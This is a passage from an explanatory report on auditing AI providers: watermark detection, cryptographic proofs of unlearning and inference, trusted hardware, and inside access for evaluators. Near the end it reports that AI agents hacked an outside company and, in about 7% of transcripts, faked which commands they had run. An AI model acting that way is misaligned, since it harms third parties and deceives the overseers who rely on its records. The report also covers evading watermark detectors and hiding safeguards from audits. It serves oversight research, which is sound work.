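Fairoze and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on the provider's own detector. Someone with a private document, such as a summary of their medical records, may not want to send it to the provider. The provider may also have a conflict of interest, for example if a court wants to know whether the provider's model wrote something harmful. Publishing the secret key would solve both problems, but then anyone could add the watermark to their own text.

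#### Signatures hidden in the text

Their solution uses a digital signature, which a provider creates with a secret key and anyone can check with a public one. The software hides the signature in the text as follows:

1. The model writes an opening block of tokens in the usual way.
2. The software computes a hash of the block, a short string of bits that acts as a fingerprint, and signs it. It adds extra bits for error correction and scrambles the result with a second hash so that it looks random.
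3. For each bit of the scrambled signature, the model writes another block of tokens. If the hash of that block doesn't give the right bit, the software discards the block and the model tries again.

Step 3 is called rejection sampling. About half of all blocks have the right hash, so each bit takes two attempts on average. Anyone can check a text by recovering the bits, unscrambling them and using the public key to verify the signature. A forger can't sign a new text, so they would have to copy a long stretch of genuine marked text.

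Embedding a 300-bit signature at five tokens per bit would take 1,500 tokens, or roughly 1,100 words, before any error correction. The scheme guarantees detection only if a long enough stretch of text survives unchanged, so it would often miss a student's edited essay. It suits an auditor checking a provider much better, because the auditor can ask the service for long replies and test them unedited. Milis and colleagues conclude that no cryptographic scheme is yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at the same time.

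#### A public registry

Fu, Qian and colleagues (2026) try to make public checking more robust in *DHMARK*. The provider signs a short string of bits, called a payload, and publishes it in a registry. The software expands the payload into many yes-or-no equations, such as "bits 3 and 9 are different". Each token counts as a vote on one equation, and the software favours tokens whose votes match the correct answer.

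To check a text, a verifier takes the majority vote on each equation and compares the results with each signed payload in the registry. Unmarked text should agree with a payload on about half the equations, and marked text on noticeably more. If the text loses a few words, the verifier loses some votes but keeps the rest, whereas Fairoze and colleagues' scheme has to recover a whole signature.

In the main experiment, with a 32-bit payload and 30 prompts for each test, the detector accepted all the unedited marked texts and at least 29 of 30 after each of eight kinds of editing or reuse. It rejected all the unmarked texts and all the texts checked against the wrong context. But if each of these control tests also had 30 texts, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10%, which would be far too high for accusing someone of using AI.

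The provider uses a secret key to calculate each token's vote. If anyone could calculate the votes easily, an attacker could write text that matched a payload the provider had already signed. Fu and colleagues assume that outsiders will have some way to check the votes without the key, and they suggest several kinds of cryptography that might work, but they leave this important part of the design unfinished.

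Verification also requires a "public context" that includes the prompt. An auditor who sent the prompt has it, but a journalist who finds a suspicious paragraph online may not.

#### Proving that a secret detector ran correctly

A provider could also prove that it ran the detector correctly without revealing its key. Fu and colleagues describe one such scheme, PVMark, which uses a zero-knowledge proof. This addresses the conflict of interest only if the provider committed to one key in advance. Otherwise it could run the detector correctly with the wrong key and truthfully report that it had found no watermark. The provider still runs the detector, so a person with a confidential document would have to show it to the provider.

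### What a public detector gives attackers

Providers usually keep detectors private because an attacker could use one to remove a watermark or forge it on someone else's text. Milis and colleagues measured how much access to a detector would help an attacker. They tried to remove watermarks from AI-written answers averaging 360 tokens, and to add them to human-written ones. In one set of trials, the attacker got either no information from the detector, a yes-or-no answer, or a score for every token. The table shows the attacker's success rates against the basic scheme from the cat and dog example.

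| Information from the detector | Removal by rephrasing | Removal by changing 10% of words | Forgery by rephrasing | Forgery by changing 10% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Yes or no | 81.4% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Score for every token | 99.9% | 72.2% | 20.8% | 56.3% |

Attackers removed most watermarks by rephrasing the text, even without access to a detector, so keeping the detector private gave limited protection. An attacker who got only yes-or-no answers from the detector mainly learned when to stop, which reduced the damage to the text. Scores for individual tokens were much more dangerous because attackers could see which words to change. Publishing a single p-value for the whole text would be nearly as risky, since an attacker could find a word's score by removing the word and checking how the p-value changed.

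Keeping the watermark key secret makes independent auditing difficult. A yes-or-no detection service is fairly safe to offer to the public, but the provider runs it and could give false answers. To run the detector independently, an auditor needs the key or something equivalent, which would also reveal every token's score. A provider can share the key with a few auditors under a confidentiality agreement, but not with everyone.

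#### Publishing half of the watermark

Milis and colleagues propose a compromise in which the software uses a public key for about half of the tokens and a private key for the rest. Anyone can check the public half, while the provider checks both halves and compares their scores, which should be similar in untampered text. An attacker who uses the public detector to raise or lower the public score changes the private score less, so the two no longer match.

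The extra test caught many forgeries, but attackers who knew about it could sometimes evade it by limiting how far they moved the public score. When these attackers could see a score for every token and change up to a fifth of the words, up to 44.7% of the human-written texts passed both of the provider's tests. A court should hesitate to rely on a detector that attackers can fool this often, although Milis and colleagues call the liability "real but bounded". Limiting the public detector to yes-or-no answers would remove most of this risk, because forgery rarely succeeded when attackers saw only those answers.

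Splitting the key also weakens the signal in each half. Suppose the provider in the green-list example had used a public key for half of the 200 tokens. The public detector would find a surplus of about 15 green tokens instead of 30, so z would fall from 4.24 to 2.12. The provider could combine both keys and reach a z of about 3 on the same text. The public detector would need 800 tokens to get back to 4.24, which an auditor testing a service can easily collect but a short email won't contain.

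### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their outputs in a way that machines can detect. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains that this duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems, while systems already on the market had until 2 December. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, introduced the later date.

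The Commission published a code of practice in June 2026 to help companies comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but the marking duty applies either way. Anthropic says it and about 190 others have signed. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, signatories must offer detection tools to stakeholders such as users, researchers and companies that deploy AI systems. The tools must usually be free, but smaller providers may charge if running them is expensive.

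Anthropic and OpenAI have so far restricted access to their text detectors. Anthropic's is available to regulators, law enforcement, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, as well as some businesses that have to check their own Claude outputs. OpenAI approves researchers and expert organisations case by case. Rijo reports that OpenAI kept its detector off the public web, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false alarms.

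OpenAI has been more open with images and audio than with text. Its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a public tool that looks for watermarks and signed metadata in both kinds of file. If the tool finds neither, it gives no firm conclusion about where the file came from. For text, OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) stresses the limits of current watermarks and says access to the detector will start with researchers.

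Despite these restrictions, a regulator or an approved researcher could audit the marking duty by collecting replies from a service and submitting them to its detector. The code's access rules, as Slaughter and May summarises them, don't require providers to hand over the key, so the auditor would still have to trust the provider to run the detector honestly.

The auditor also needs to know which outputs should have a mark. Anthropic lists the supported models and applies the watermark worldwide, including when customers reach Claude through other companies' cloud services. It warns that some older models may not mark text reliably if a customer changes the sampling settings. An auditor can test for the watermark by choosing a listed model, keeping the default settings and checking enough long replies.

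OpenAI's promise is harder to test. The company is adding watermarks to "eligible" ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, but Rijo notes that it hasn't published the eligibility criteria. An auditor who received 20 unmarked replies wouldn't know whether OpenAI had broken its promise or had never intended to mark them. OpenAI's API customers have to switch the watermark on themselves, so unmarked text from another company's app may also be consistent with OpenAI's policy.

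### Why watermarks are easier to audit

Outside tests of unlearning, editing and steering usually rely on side effects that the developer would prefer to eliminate. Watermarks avoid this problem because a provider can give an auditor strong evidence by sharing the key, without making the mark more visible to users.

A developer could also use watermarks to make a hidden safeguard easier to audit. It could use a separate key to add a watermark, invisible to users, to the replies that the safeguard changed. An auditor given that key could then estimate how often the safeguard acted and on which subjects. But the developer could leave the watermark off some of the changed replies, and the auditor could not use the key to find them. To rule that out, the auditor would need proof of which program produced each reply.

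## Cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware

A developer can use two cryptographic tools together to prove which weights produced a reply, or how it changed a model, without showing anyone the weights or the training data. A commitment fixes the data in advance, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that the developer did a stated calculation on that data correctly.

### Commitments

A developer commits to a model by publishing a short string computed from its weights. A good commitment is binding, meaning nobody can find a second set of weights that fits the same string. It is also hiding, meaning the string reveals nothing about the weights.

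A developer can make a simple commitment to a model's weights by publishing their hash, or short fingerprint. The commitment is binding because nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. It doesn't fully hide the weights, though, because someone who guesses the file can hash the guess and compare. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn in *zkLLMPoT* that this matters for AI models, since a row of low-precision weights has a small range of likely values. The developer can prevent such guessing by mixing a secret random number into the data before hashing it.

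A Merkle tree lets the developer reveal one part of a file at a time. The software cuts the file into pieces, hashes each piece, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one remains, which the developer publishes. If the file has about a million pieces, the developer can later show that a particular piece belongs to it by revealing that piece and 20 hashes.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement might be that a model with the committed weights produces a given reply from a given prompt. An honest prover must always succeed, and a dishonest one must have only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false statement.

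Several of the systems below use a method called sumcheck. Suppose a developer claims that g(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy adds up to 9 over the four points where x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The developer adds up g over y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, 7x + 1.
2. The auditor puts in x = 0 and x = 1, gets 1 and 8, and confirms that they add up to 9. The auditor then picks a random value, x = 5, which gives 36.
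3. The developer sends g(5, y) = 16y + 10.
4. The auditor confirms that 10 + 26 = 36 and picks another random value, y = 3, which gives 58.
5. The auditor calculates g(5, 3) directly and confirms that it is 58.

A developer who claimed a total of 10 would have to send a different line in step 1. Two different lines cross at most once, so a random x almost certainly gives the wrong value, and the error carries through to step 5. Liang and colleagues draw x from about 2²⁵⁵ numbers. The method also saves the auditor a lot of work, because checking a sum with a billion terms takes only 30 rounds.

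Each output of a neural network layer is a sum of inputs multiplied by weights, so sumcheck can verify a layer. The auditor can't do step 5 alone because the weights are secret, so the developer uses the commitment to prove the value at that one random point. Random masks hide what the earlier messages would otherwise reveal. For operations that aren't sums of products, the developer proves that each result matches an entry in a public table.

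The developer can also replace the auditor's random choices with hashes of everything sent so far. Anyone can then check the finished proof without having taken part.

### A proof of unlearning, step by step

*zkUnlearner* applies these tools to exact unlearning. The procedure is as follows:

1. The developer publishes commitments to the training data and the original model.
2. A person who wants a record removed privately tells the developer which one. The developer gives that record a 0 and every record it will keep a 1, then publishes a commitment to this list of bits. The data's owners check and sign it.
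3. The developer retrains the model. Wherever the training rule uses a record, the software multiplies that record's contribution by its bit.
4. The developer publishes a commitment to the new model and a zero-knowledge proof that every training step followed the rule.
5. The auditor checks the proof against the commitments.

If gᵢ is the gradient for record i and bᵢ is its bit, the average gradient in step 3 is Σbᵢgᵢ / Σbᵢ. With gradients of 2, 4, 6 and 8 and bits of 1, 1, 0 and 1, the average is 14/3, so the third record has no effect. The rule must also fix the starting weights, because otherwise the developer could start "retraining" from the old model, which was already trained on the excluded record.

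This bit-masking method keeps the number of removed records secret. An earlier framework moved the hashes of removed records to a public list, so anyone could count them. Bits can also cover parts of a record, such as the pixels that show a face. When a later request arrives, the software combines the old and new bits so that a 0 can never turn back into a 1.

#### Preventing forged batches

A developer could follow every step and still keep a record's influence by choosing batches that imitate it, as in the forging attack described earlier. *zkUnlearner* prevents this by selecting the batches with a verifiable random function, which produces random-looking numbers from a secret key, along with proof that they came from that key. With 256 records, one of them removed, and batches of 10, a developer choosing freely would have about 270 million billion possible batches. The random function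 leaves 26 in each pass through the data. The developer must register its key beforehand so that it can't try many keys until one gives convenient batches.

This doesn't help if the data contains a near-copy of the removed record, because honest random batches will include the copy. The developer therefore also has to prove whether any record in a batch has nearly the same gradient as the removed one. *zkUnlearner* leaves open what should happen if one does. The near-copy may belong to someone who wants it kept, and people could abuse removal requests to get other people's data deleted.

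The tests used very small models. For a network with four inputs and four hidden units, proving one training step on 50 records took 0.94 seconds. Checking the 192-byte proof took 0.2 seconds. More training steps wouldn't make the proof larger or slower for the auditor to check, but the developer's proving time would grow in proportion and soon become impractical.

### Approximate unlearning

*ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2025) avoids retraining. In its setting, a company's model runs on users' phones, and each phone adapts the model to private data. When the company wants something removed from the model, each phone has to prove that it made the change. The company is the verifier here, but a developer could use the same kind of proof to convince an auditor.

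The company publishes a list of weights to set to zero, chosen for their influence on the forget set. The phone then adjusts its other weights to protect its accuracy on the user's data. If δ is the change to the weights, the best adjustment satisfies

Cδ + Eλ = 0,

where C estimates how much the user's data depends on each weight, E marks the weights on the list and λ is a set of numbers that the phone also has to find. The proof shows only that the phone's answer fits this equation and that the listed weights are now zero. This is much cheaper than proving each step of the search for the answer, just as it is easier to check that 3 solves 2x = 6 than to check someone's working. The proof takes C as given, however, so a dishonest phone could commit to an invented C and get a different adjustment.

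The main test used ViT-B/16, an image classifier with about 86 million weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 89.5% to 50.2%, almost exactly what retraining gave. Accuracy on the user's data fell from 81.0% to 80.9%. The 401.5 MB proof took 2.0 hours to produce and 10 minutes to check. The researchers scaled up measurements of small pieces to estimate that a proof of full retraining would take 25 million hours, or nearly 2,900 years.

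Maheri and colleagues distinguish "procedural correctness", which the proof guarantees, from forgetting, which they can only measure in experiments. A developer could have flawlessly proved that it ran RMU on the model described earlier, even though that model recovered most of its hazardous abilities after training on ten unrelated examples. A proof that a specified computation ran can't show that the computation made the model safe, or that the developer and auditor specified the right one.

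### Proving a test result

An auditor may care more about what a model can do than how the developer trained it. Liang and colleagues' system, which they call a proof of training, proves a model's test score. The auditor first chooses how to score the model, and the developer commits to the weights. The auditor then chooses the test questions, so the developer can't prepare the model for them. The developer runs the test and proves the score without revealing the weights.

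A cryptographic proof of a model's score could support two of the claims an auditor has to check. To support the claim that an intervention works, the developer could prove the model's error on questions about viruses. An external filter couldn't affect the result, because the proof covers the weights directly. To support the claim that there are no side effects, the developer could commit to both the original and the changed model and prove how their scores differ on prompts the auditor picks. The auditor could then use the original as a reference model without receiving a copy that can explain how to culture a virus.

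The developer sees the questions, so the auditor needs new ones for each model. The auditor also can't tell from a poor score whether the model lacks the knowledge or would recover it with further training.

The table compares these systems with Kaizen, an earlier system that proves training steps. Its figures are those that Liang and colleagues quote.

| System | What it proves | Model | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size |
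|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *zkUnlearner* | One training step | Network with 4 hidden units | 0.94 s | 0.2 s | 192 bytes |
| Kaizen | One training step | VGG-11, 10.1 million weights | 882 s | 0.13 s | 1.63 MB |
| ZK-APEX | One unlearning update | ViT-B/16, about 86 million weights | 2.0 hours | 10 min | 401.5 MB |
| zkLLMPoT | One test on 512 tokens | Four models, 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | 41–59 s | Under 0.5 s | 17–20 MiB |

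Liang and colleagues also report a proving time of 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. They timed the main operations separately, on artificial inputs, and added up the times, so a complete proof might take longer. Committing to the weights took another 138 to 206 seconds for the four smaller models, but a developer has to do that only once per model.

Proofs of training are much further from practical use. At Kaizen's speed, proving 1,000 training steps for a network with 10 million weights would take about ten days. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has about 40,000 times as many weights.

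### Proving which model wrote a reply

A company could prove a high test score for one model and serve another. To rule this out, it has to prove that the replies it serves come from the same committed weights it tested.

These proofs used to be practical only for small models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that a proof for GPT-2 Small took 104 seconds on a 32-thread processor with a context of only 16 tokens, and one for GPT-2 Large took 526 seconds. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a system called zkLLM took 388 seconds on a graphics chip to prove a run of Llama-2-7B.

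Two systems from November 2026 handle much larger models. Anthropic announced FlashProve in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), which suggests uses ranging from consumer products to checking whether companies comply with limits on the pace of AI development. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes the second system and compares it with FlashProve.

| | Sable | FlashProve |
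|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick, with 400.7 billion weights, of which each token uses 16.15 billion |
| Longest text | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Speed on one graphics chip | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 s | About 111 tokens per second |
| Proof size | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 18.8 MB per request |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |
| What it checks | The whole reply, including random choices and where it stops | One token by default |

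FlashProve has an optional setting that checks every token of a stored reply, but the standard is looser than requiring the most likely token each time. It doesn't check random sampling, and it accepts a truncated reply as a valid shorter one. A safeguard that slightly changed the choice between likely tokens, or that trimmed replies, might therefore pass.

Proving a reply still takes far more resources than generating it. Proving with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the same tokens. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. The cost can still be modest. Solberg estimates 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request.

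At that price, an auditor could afford to check a random sample of replies. The company would first commit to every reply it had sent, and the auditor would then choose which ones the company had to prove came from the unmodified system. For the rare hypothetical safeguard described earlier, a sample of 10,000 replies would probably include at least one that the safeguard had changed, and the proofs would cost about $640. One changed reply would be enough to detect the safeguard, because the company couldn't produce a proof for it. Without proofs, the auditor would need far more requests.

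#### Serving a model that allows proofs

Language models usually run on floating-point numbers, so rounding can make the results depend on the order of the calculations and on how many requests the computer processes together. Sable and FlashProve therefore replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and always gives the same result for the same input. The company has to serve that version, or it cannot prove honest replies.

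The replacement changes the model. On a standard set of texts, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time. If mismatches were independent, a ten-token reply would match the original's only 23% of the time. Different replies aren't necessarily worse. Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

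Proofs can also leak secrets or contain mistakes. Solberg calculates that Sable would reveal a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, so Sable currently suits open-weight models. FlashProve hides the weights, but one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of requests. Sable's arithmetic wraps around at about two billion, as a clock does at twelve. Without strict limits on every quantity, a developer could exploit this to make a false equation look true. Computer-checked mathematics confirms that FlashProve's protocol is secure, but engineers have checked the programs that implement it only by testing.

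#### Cheaper checks

An auditor who has the weights can use a method that needs much less computation. *TOPLOC* has the service store a compact fingerprint of the model's activations, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The auditor reruns the request and compares fingerprints. In tests, this detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, without false alarms. The auditor needs the full prompt, including any hidden instructions, which the company may want to keep private.

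*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method in which the company commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation and reveals only those along a path through the network. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check about 12. The proof was about 3.4 MB and revealed the weights along the path. Because the method checks only a small part of the calculation, it gives a weaker guarantee than checking all of it.

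### What the commitment has to cover

Proofs of this kind could have exposed any of the methods Anthropic listed for Fable 5's hidden safeguard. If Anthropic had committed to the model's weights and published the program that ran them, it could not have produced a valid proof for a reply changed by any of these methods. The published program would have had no step that added a steering vector or rewrote a prompt, and a fine-tuned model's weights would not have matched the commitment.

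This works only because the program is public. If a company commits to a secret system prompt, it can prove that every reply used that prompt without revealing it to the auditor. A safeguard that was part of the system from the first day, as Fable 5's was, could be part of the commitment and pass every check. Publishing the program doesn't fully solve this, because a company could store a steering vector among the weights as a constant and apply it to every request. The auditor therefore needs to examine what the company committed to, or get a proof about what it contains.

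*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a commitment that covers almost the whole service: weights, number formats, hidden prompts, and the rules for choosing tokens and stopping. The company keeps serving its ordinary floating-point model and afterwards proves that a random sample of the calculations was correct to within normal rounding error. The largest complete test with a reported proving time used a model with 0.6 billion weights, and one proof took 450 seconds.

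Song's system would catch a changed system prompt, because every proof checks the prompt against the commitment. Steering is harder to catch. With the default settings, the system guarantees detection only if at least half of the calculation, weighted by compute, is wrong. Song designed it to catch companies that save money by using a cheaper model, and steering takes almost no compute. Song estimates that one kind of tampering at a single layer would count as about 4% of the calculation in an 80-layer model. If steering counted the same, the 105 samples that the default settings take from each part of the calculation would miss it only 1.4% of the time. But a company that could discard failed proofs and try again would succeed after about 70 attempts on average. An auditor could prevent this by choosing the samples after the company had committed to its calculations and allowing no second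 attempt.

The first version also leaves out external classifiers, which often decide which requests a safeguard affects. A company would have to cover them with a separate commitment. Without it, the company could prove that a weaker model wrote a reply but not that the request met the published conditions for using that model.

Proofs can also expose a misleading reason for refusing to answer. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser et al., 2025) deals with models that may abstain when they are uncertain. A provider could abuse this by making a model appear uncertain about people the provider doesn't want to serve. The system uses proofs to show that the reported confidence scores come from the deployed model, so an auditor can check whether the scores are suspiciously low for answers the model usually gets right. A chatbot provider could similarly hide a restriction by having the model say it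 doesn't know the answer.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors can report what they are running, which avoids the cost of a cryptographic proof. An audit using this method could work as follows:

1. The developer gives the auditor the serving program, and the auditor reviews it and records its hash.
2. The developer loads the program and the weights into a protected area of the chip, which hashes them.
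3. The chip signs these hashes with a key that traces back to its manufacturer. This signed statement is the attestation.
4. The program creates its own signing key inside the protected area, and the attestation includes the public half.
5. The program signs each reply, so anyone can trace the reply to the program the auditor reviewed.

The protected area can also keep each side's secrets from the other. An auditor could send it encrypted test questions, and the developer could send it encrypted weights. The program would run the test and release only a signed score. Liang and colleagues' proof hides the weights, but the developer has to see the questions.

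Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs describe a related system called Confidential Inference, in which only servers that prove they are trustworthy can decrypt data. Anthropic aims to protect its customers' data and its model weights. An auditor could use much the same equipment to check Anthropic itself, but would also need to review the program and know which version each server was running.

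Attestation, like a commitment, can't detect changes to anything it doesn't cover. If the program reads a steering vector from a file that the chip didn't hash, the attestation stays valid whatever the file contains. A separate computer could also rewrite prompts before they reach the protected area. The user's device could prevent this by encrypting the prompt so that only the attested program can read it.

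The auditor also has to trust the hardware. Song rejects attestation because it depends on the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and on the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signals such as timing or power use. Attestation also requires particular chips, and Song notes that it doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* reports that Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the threats covered by the H100 chip's confidential mode. This exclusion is serious for an audit because the company being audited may own the machine and be able to open it at any time.

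An auditor could reduce this risk by asking for attestation on every reply and a cryptographic proof for a small random sample. The company would have to serve a whole-number version of its model, as Sable requires, but would need to generate proofs only for the sample. If the company couldn't prove a reply that the chip had attested, the auditor would have reason to suspect that someone had tampered with the hardware.

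## Inside access, records and disclosure

A cryptographic proof or an attestation can show that a particular program produced a reply, but an auditor still has to read the program and compare it with what the company told its customers. That requires access to the company and its records.

### Why outside tests fall short

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, make the standard argument for inside access. A tester who can only send prompts can prove a failure exists by producing one, but can't rule failures out, however many prompts they send. They also can't examine the parts of a system separately, such as the model without its filters.

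One of the paper's examples is a chatbot that may tailor its answers to please liberal or conservative users. With output-only access, an auditor can compare replies to both groups but may miss the questions on which the replies differ. An auditor who can read the model's activations can train a classifier to guess the user's politics from them. If no classifier can do this, the model probably isn't treating the groups differently on any question. An auditor could use the same test to check whether a safeguard trained into a model depends on who is asking.

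Casper and colleagues want auditors who are judging an attempted fix to have the training data used for the fix and the model's weights from before and after it. The earlier weights would give the auditor a reference model.

However, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats output-only access as the minimum for any informative audit, because it tests how the system behaves in practice. An auditor who studies only weights and source code may be studying a different system from the one customers use.

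Companies worry that inside access will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses on the company's servers, or work on site under confidentiality agreements. On-site inspection is normal in some other fields. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs more than 300 inspectors for nuclear facilities. Remote access needs careful rules, because a small subset of a model's weights is probably safe to share, but the products of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the model. Auditors may also be less of a risk than employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

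An auditor's approval means less when they can examine less. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) explains that below a certain level of access, auditors can offer only "limited assurance". Sometimes they can confirm what a policy is meant to do but not whether it works.

### What companies have granted

In 2025 outsiders mostly examined single models or checked a company's own account of its risks. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release and reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risks.

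In early 2026 METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, the models' raw written reasoning, and non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. The companies had no right to approve the final report, but they could redact non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could also withdraw without METR disclosing it, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

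METR also acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies. It left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week review in which two outside evaluators with access to code, documents and staff found several new weaknesses in how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents.

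In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published that month, recommends that such evaluators work continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators will instead examine this information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic began with METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings.

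Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Its partnership with Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses adopt AI, will test that standard. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

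OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that give the team selected training checkpoints and "training intervention records", which an auditor of unlearning would want. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

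Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of a six-week visit beginning in December. Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

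Both groups have kept the right to describe these limits. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined, and Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm an employee's statement. Readers can then tell whether the auditors looked and found nothing or were unable to look.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

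OpenAI's four assessments cover its models' behaviour and its internal safety work. The announced topics don't include whether the company changes customers' answers without telling them, though an auditor could use much of the same access to find out. The answer might not stay true for long, because a company can switch on a steering vector in minutes. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding list the conditions it depends on and lapse when those conditions change.

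### Records that cover the time between visits

A developer that has used unlearning or model editing can keep signed checkpoints from before and after the change. A digital signature shows who signed a file but not when, so the developer could produce a convenient "before" version later. It can prevent this by giving an outsider the hash of each checkpoint on the day the checkpoint is created. The auditor can then compare the two versions, preferably under supervision, since the comparison may reveal the removed data. Signed checkpoints don't show which version customers use, and they contain no trace of steering.

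For steering or rerouting, the equivalent record is a log. Each entry would give the time of a request, the rule it triggered and what the software did. If each entry includes a hash of the previous one, and the auditor collects the latest hash each day, the company can't alter or delete older entries without being detected.

The company could still leave an entry out of the log in the first place. The auditor can look for gaps if the company logs every request, including those where it didn't intervene, and customers volunteer some of their past requests to check against the log. If 1% of all requests are missing, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including a missing one. If only the secretly altered replies are missing, and they make up 0.03% of traffic, the auditor needs about 10,000 requests for the same chance. A dishonest company might instead write "no action" beside a reply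 it had changed. A search for missing entries won't catch that, so the auditor would also need attestation of the program that writes the log.

Logs can be incomplete even when a company cooperates. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI invited outside investigators to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) recounts that the investigators planned to spend two days on site but returned twice, first because of questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data and then because the data was incomplete. The final dataset still lacked a small part of the agents' activity.

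In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, the agents had also tampered with the evidence by making it appear that they ran a different command from the one they ran. A company should therefore keep its intervention log where the model can't write to it. The investigators also had more text than they could read, and gave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable". METR later listed what such investigations need, which according to The Decoder includes complete transcripts, interviews with staff, searches of the training data and the ability to run the models involved.

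#### Counts of triggers and mistakes

A company that can't share its log can publish totals, as Anthropic did when it estimated that Fable 5's hidden safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic. Totals reveal little about individual customers, but their meaning depends on how the company calculates them.

Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day and its safeguard changes the replies to 3,000 of them. An auditor reads a random 200 of those 3,000 requests and judges 30 harmless. About 15% of the safeguard's interventions are then mistakes, with a margin of error of roughly five percentage points. At that rate, the safeguard changes the replies to about 450 harmless requests a day. The company could also divide 450 by the nearly 10 million harmless requests it receives and truthfully report a false positive rate of 0.0045%. Customers whose work is close to what the safeguard targets would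 learn much more from the 15%.

Someone also has to decide what counts as harmless, and a company that defines the target broadly will find few harmless requests among those the safeguard acted on. To estimate how many dangerous requests the safeguard missed, the auditor would have to sample the requests it did not act on. Because so few of those are dangerous, a random sample might contain no dangerous requests.

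#### Changelogs

With a dated changelog, an auditor knows when to compare one version with another. Outsiders can also check the changelog against their own measurements. If a daily statistical test detects a lasting change and the changelog has no entry for that date, the auditor can ask why. Finding no change is weaker evidence that nothing changed, because the test may miss a small or rare intervention.

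A company can write changelog entries that are too vague to be useful, or edit old ones. It can also remove figures from the document itself, as Anthropic did with the Fable 5 system card. Keeping every old version online would solve these problems and cost almost nothing.

### How much to tell the public

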